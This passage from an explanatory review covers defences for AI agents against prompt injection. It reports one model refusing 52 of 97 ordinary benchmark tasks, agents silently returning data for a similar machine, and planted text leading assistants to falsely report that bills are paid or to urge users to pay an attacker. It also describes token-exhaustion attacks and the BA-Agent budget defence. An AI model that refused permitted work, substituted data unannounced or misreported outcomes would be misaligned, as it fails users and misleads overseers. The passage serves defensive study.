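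Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with separate protection, as modest. That is true for Fable 5, although it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 to 16 points more with multi-CaMeL than with separate protection. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, the extra loss averaged 3.2 points across the five models. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of those tasks with multi-CaMeL and 87.5% without CaMeL.

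Planning in advance also caused ordinary mistakes. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The agent above it had already written its program, so it could continue without noticing the substitution.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Extending it to agents that share a memory or communicate as equals would need further work. The current interpreter can also miss indirect influence, for example when an untrusted condition determines a value that is still labelled trusted.

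### Running up the bill

An attacker can also make an agent waste money without diverting it from the user's task. Developers usually pay for a model by the token, and an agent normally resends its earlier messages with each call. If planted text adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation and the agent makes 12 more calls, the developer pays for up to 120,000 extra tokens. The agent may still complete its task, such as paying an €84.20 invoice correctly, so neither the attack success rate nor utility would reflect the extra cost.

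*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found that the cost per query increased by up to 658 times. The paper considers three kinds of attack: text that stays in the conversation and adds to the cost of every later call, oversized tool results, and repeated errors that keep the agent retrying. A policy on tool calls may fail to stop any of them, because each call can be legitimate. Using a model to check tool results could even add to the cost, since that model has to read the extra text too.

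Their defence, BA-Agent, enforces a token budget with ordinary code outside the model:

1. A trusted program divides the task into fixed subtasks. A subtask can start only after the program has confirmed in the application's own records that the subtasks it depends on are complete.
2. Each subtask gets one budget, based on past runs without attacks and the size of its first request. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew the budget.
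3. Before each model call, a gateway reserves the most that the call could cost. It charges the actual cost afterwards and releases the rest.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can draw on a recovery pool. The whole task shares this pool, and nothing can refill it.

Suppose a task has a limit of 100,000 tokens, with 20,000 set aside for recovery. The step that reads the bill has a limit of 15,000 and has used 9,000 when the agent proposes a call that could use 7,000 more. The gateway blocks the call because the step's total could reach 16,000. If the providers' token counts are correct, the whole task cannot use more than 100,000 tokens.

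Chen and colleagues compared BA-Agent with an agent that had the same subtasks but no such budgets. Without an attack, both completed 76% of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The results for the heaviest version of each attack varied widely:

| Attack | Tokens without BA-Agent | Reduction with BA-Agent | Change in task success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
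| Text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 |

BA-Agent's clearest success was against oversized tool results. A simple length limit might have achieved much of the same saving, but the comparison didn't include one. The size and number of attacks were also fixed, so the tests don't show what an attacker who knew the budgets could do.

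A budget limits the developer's costs, but an attacker who uses it up can stop the agent from completing tasks. Under the heaviest attack with text that stays in the conversation, BA-Agent completed only 43% of tasks. Across all strengths of that attack, it completed 58% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% without it. A bank that only cut off expensive tasks would control its costs, but an attacker could still stop many customers from paying their bills.

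BA-Agent also assumes that the gateway, the application's records and the program that sets the budgets are free from tampering. Someone has to define the subtasks in advance, which would be difficult for a to-do list that nobody has read yet.

### Harm through text alone

Access rules and the separation of planning from untrusted data can't stop an assistant from falsely reporting that an electricity bill has been paid, because the report involves no forbidden action. A misleading summary of a contract or a medical report could do more damage. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from what the system is meant to prevent.

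The text can also persuade the user to do what the agent can't. Suppose Progent prevents the assistant from paying the attacker's account. The assistant could instead tell the customer that the electricity company has changed banks and ask them to pay the new account themselves. The customer has permission to pay anyone, so the agent's access rules don't prevent the payment. Narisetty and colleagues expect this risk to grow as people act on more text written by agents, but they offer no measurements or tested remedy.

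Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or filtering them out, can help here because both act before the model writes its answer. But they remain unreliable against determined attackers and don't address a document that is simply false. A system that tracks where data came from could also warn the user that a summary relies on an untrusted source. The warning wouldn't show which sentence was wrong, and users might learn to ignore it as they do other prompts.

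Ordinary code can check some of a model's claims. BA-Agent looks in the application's records to see whether a subtask is complete, instead of relying on the model's statement. Chen and colleagues designed this check to control spending, but a bank could use the same idea to show customers whether a bill has been paid, whatever the assistant says. The method works only when a database holds the answer, so it can't confirm that a summary of a long contract is fair.
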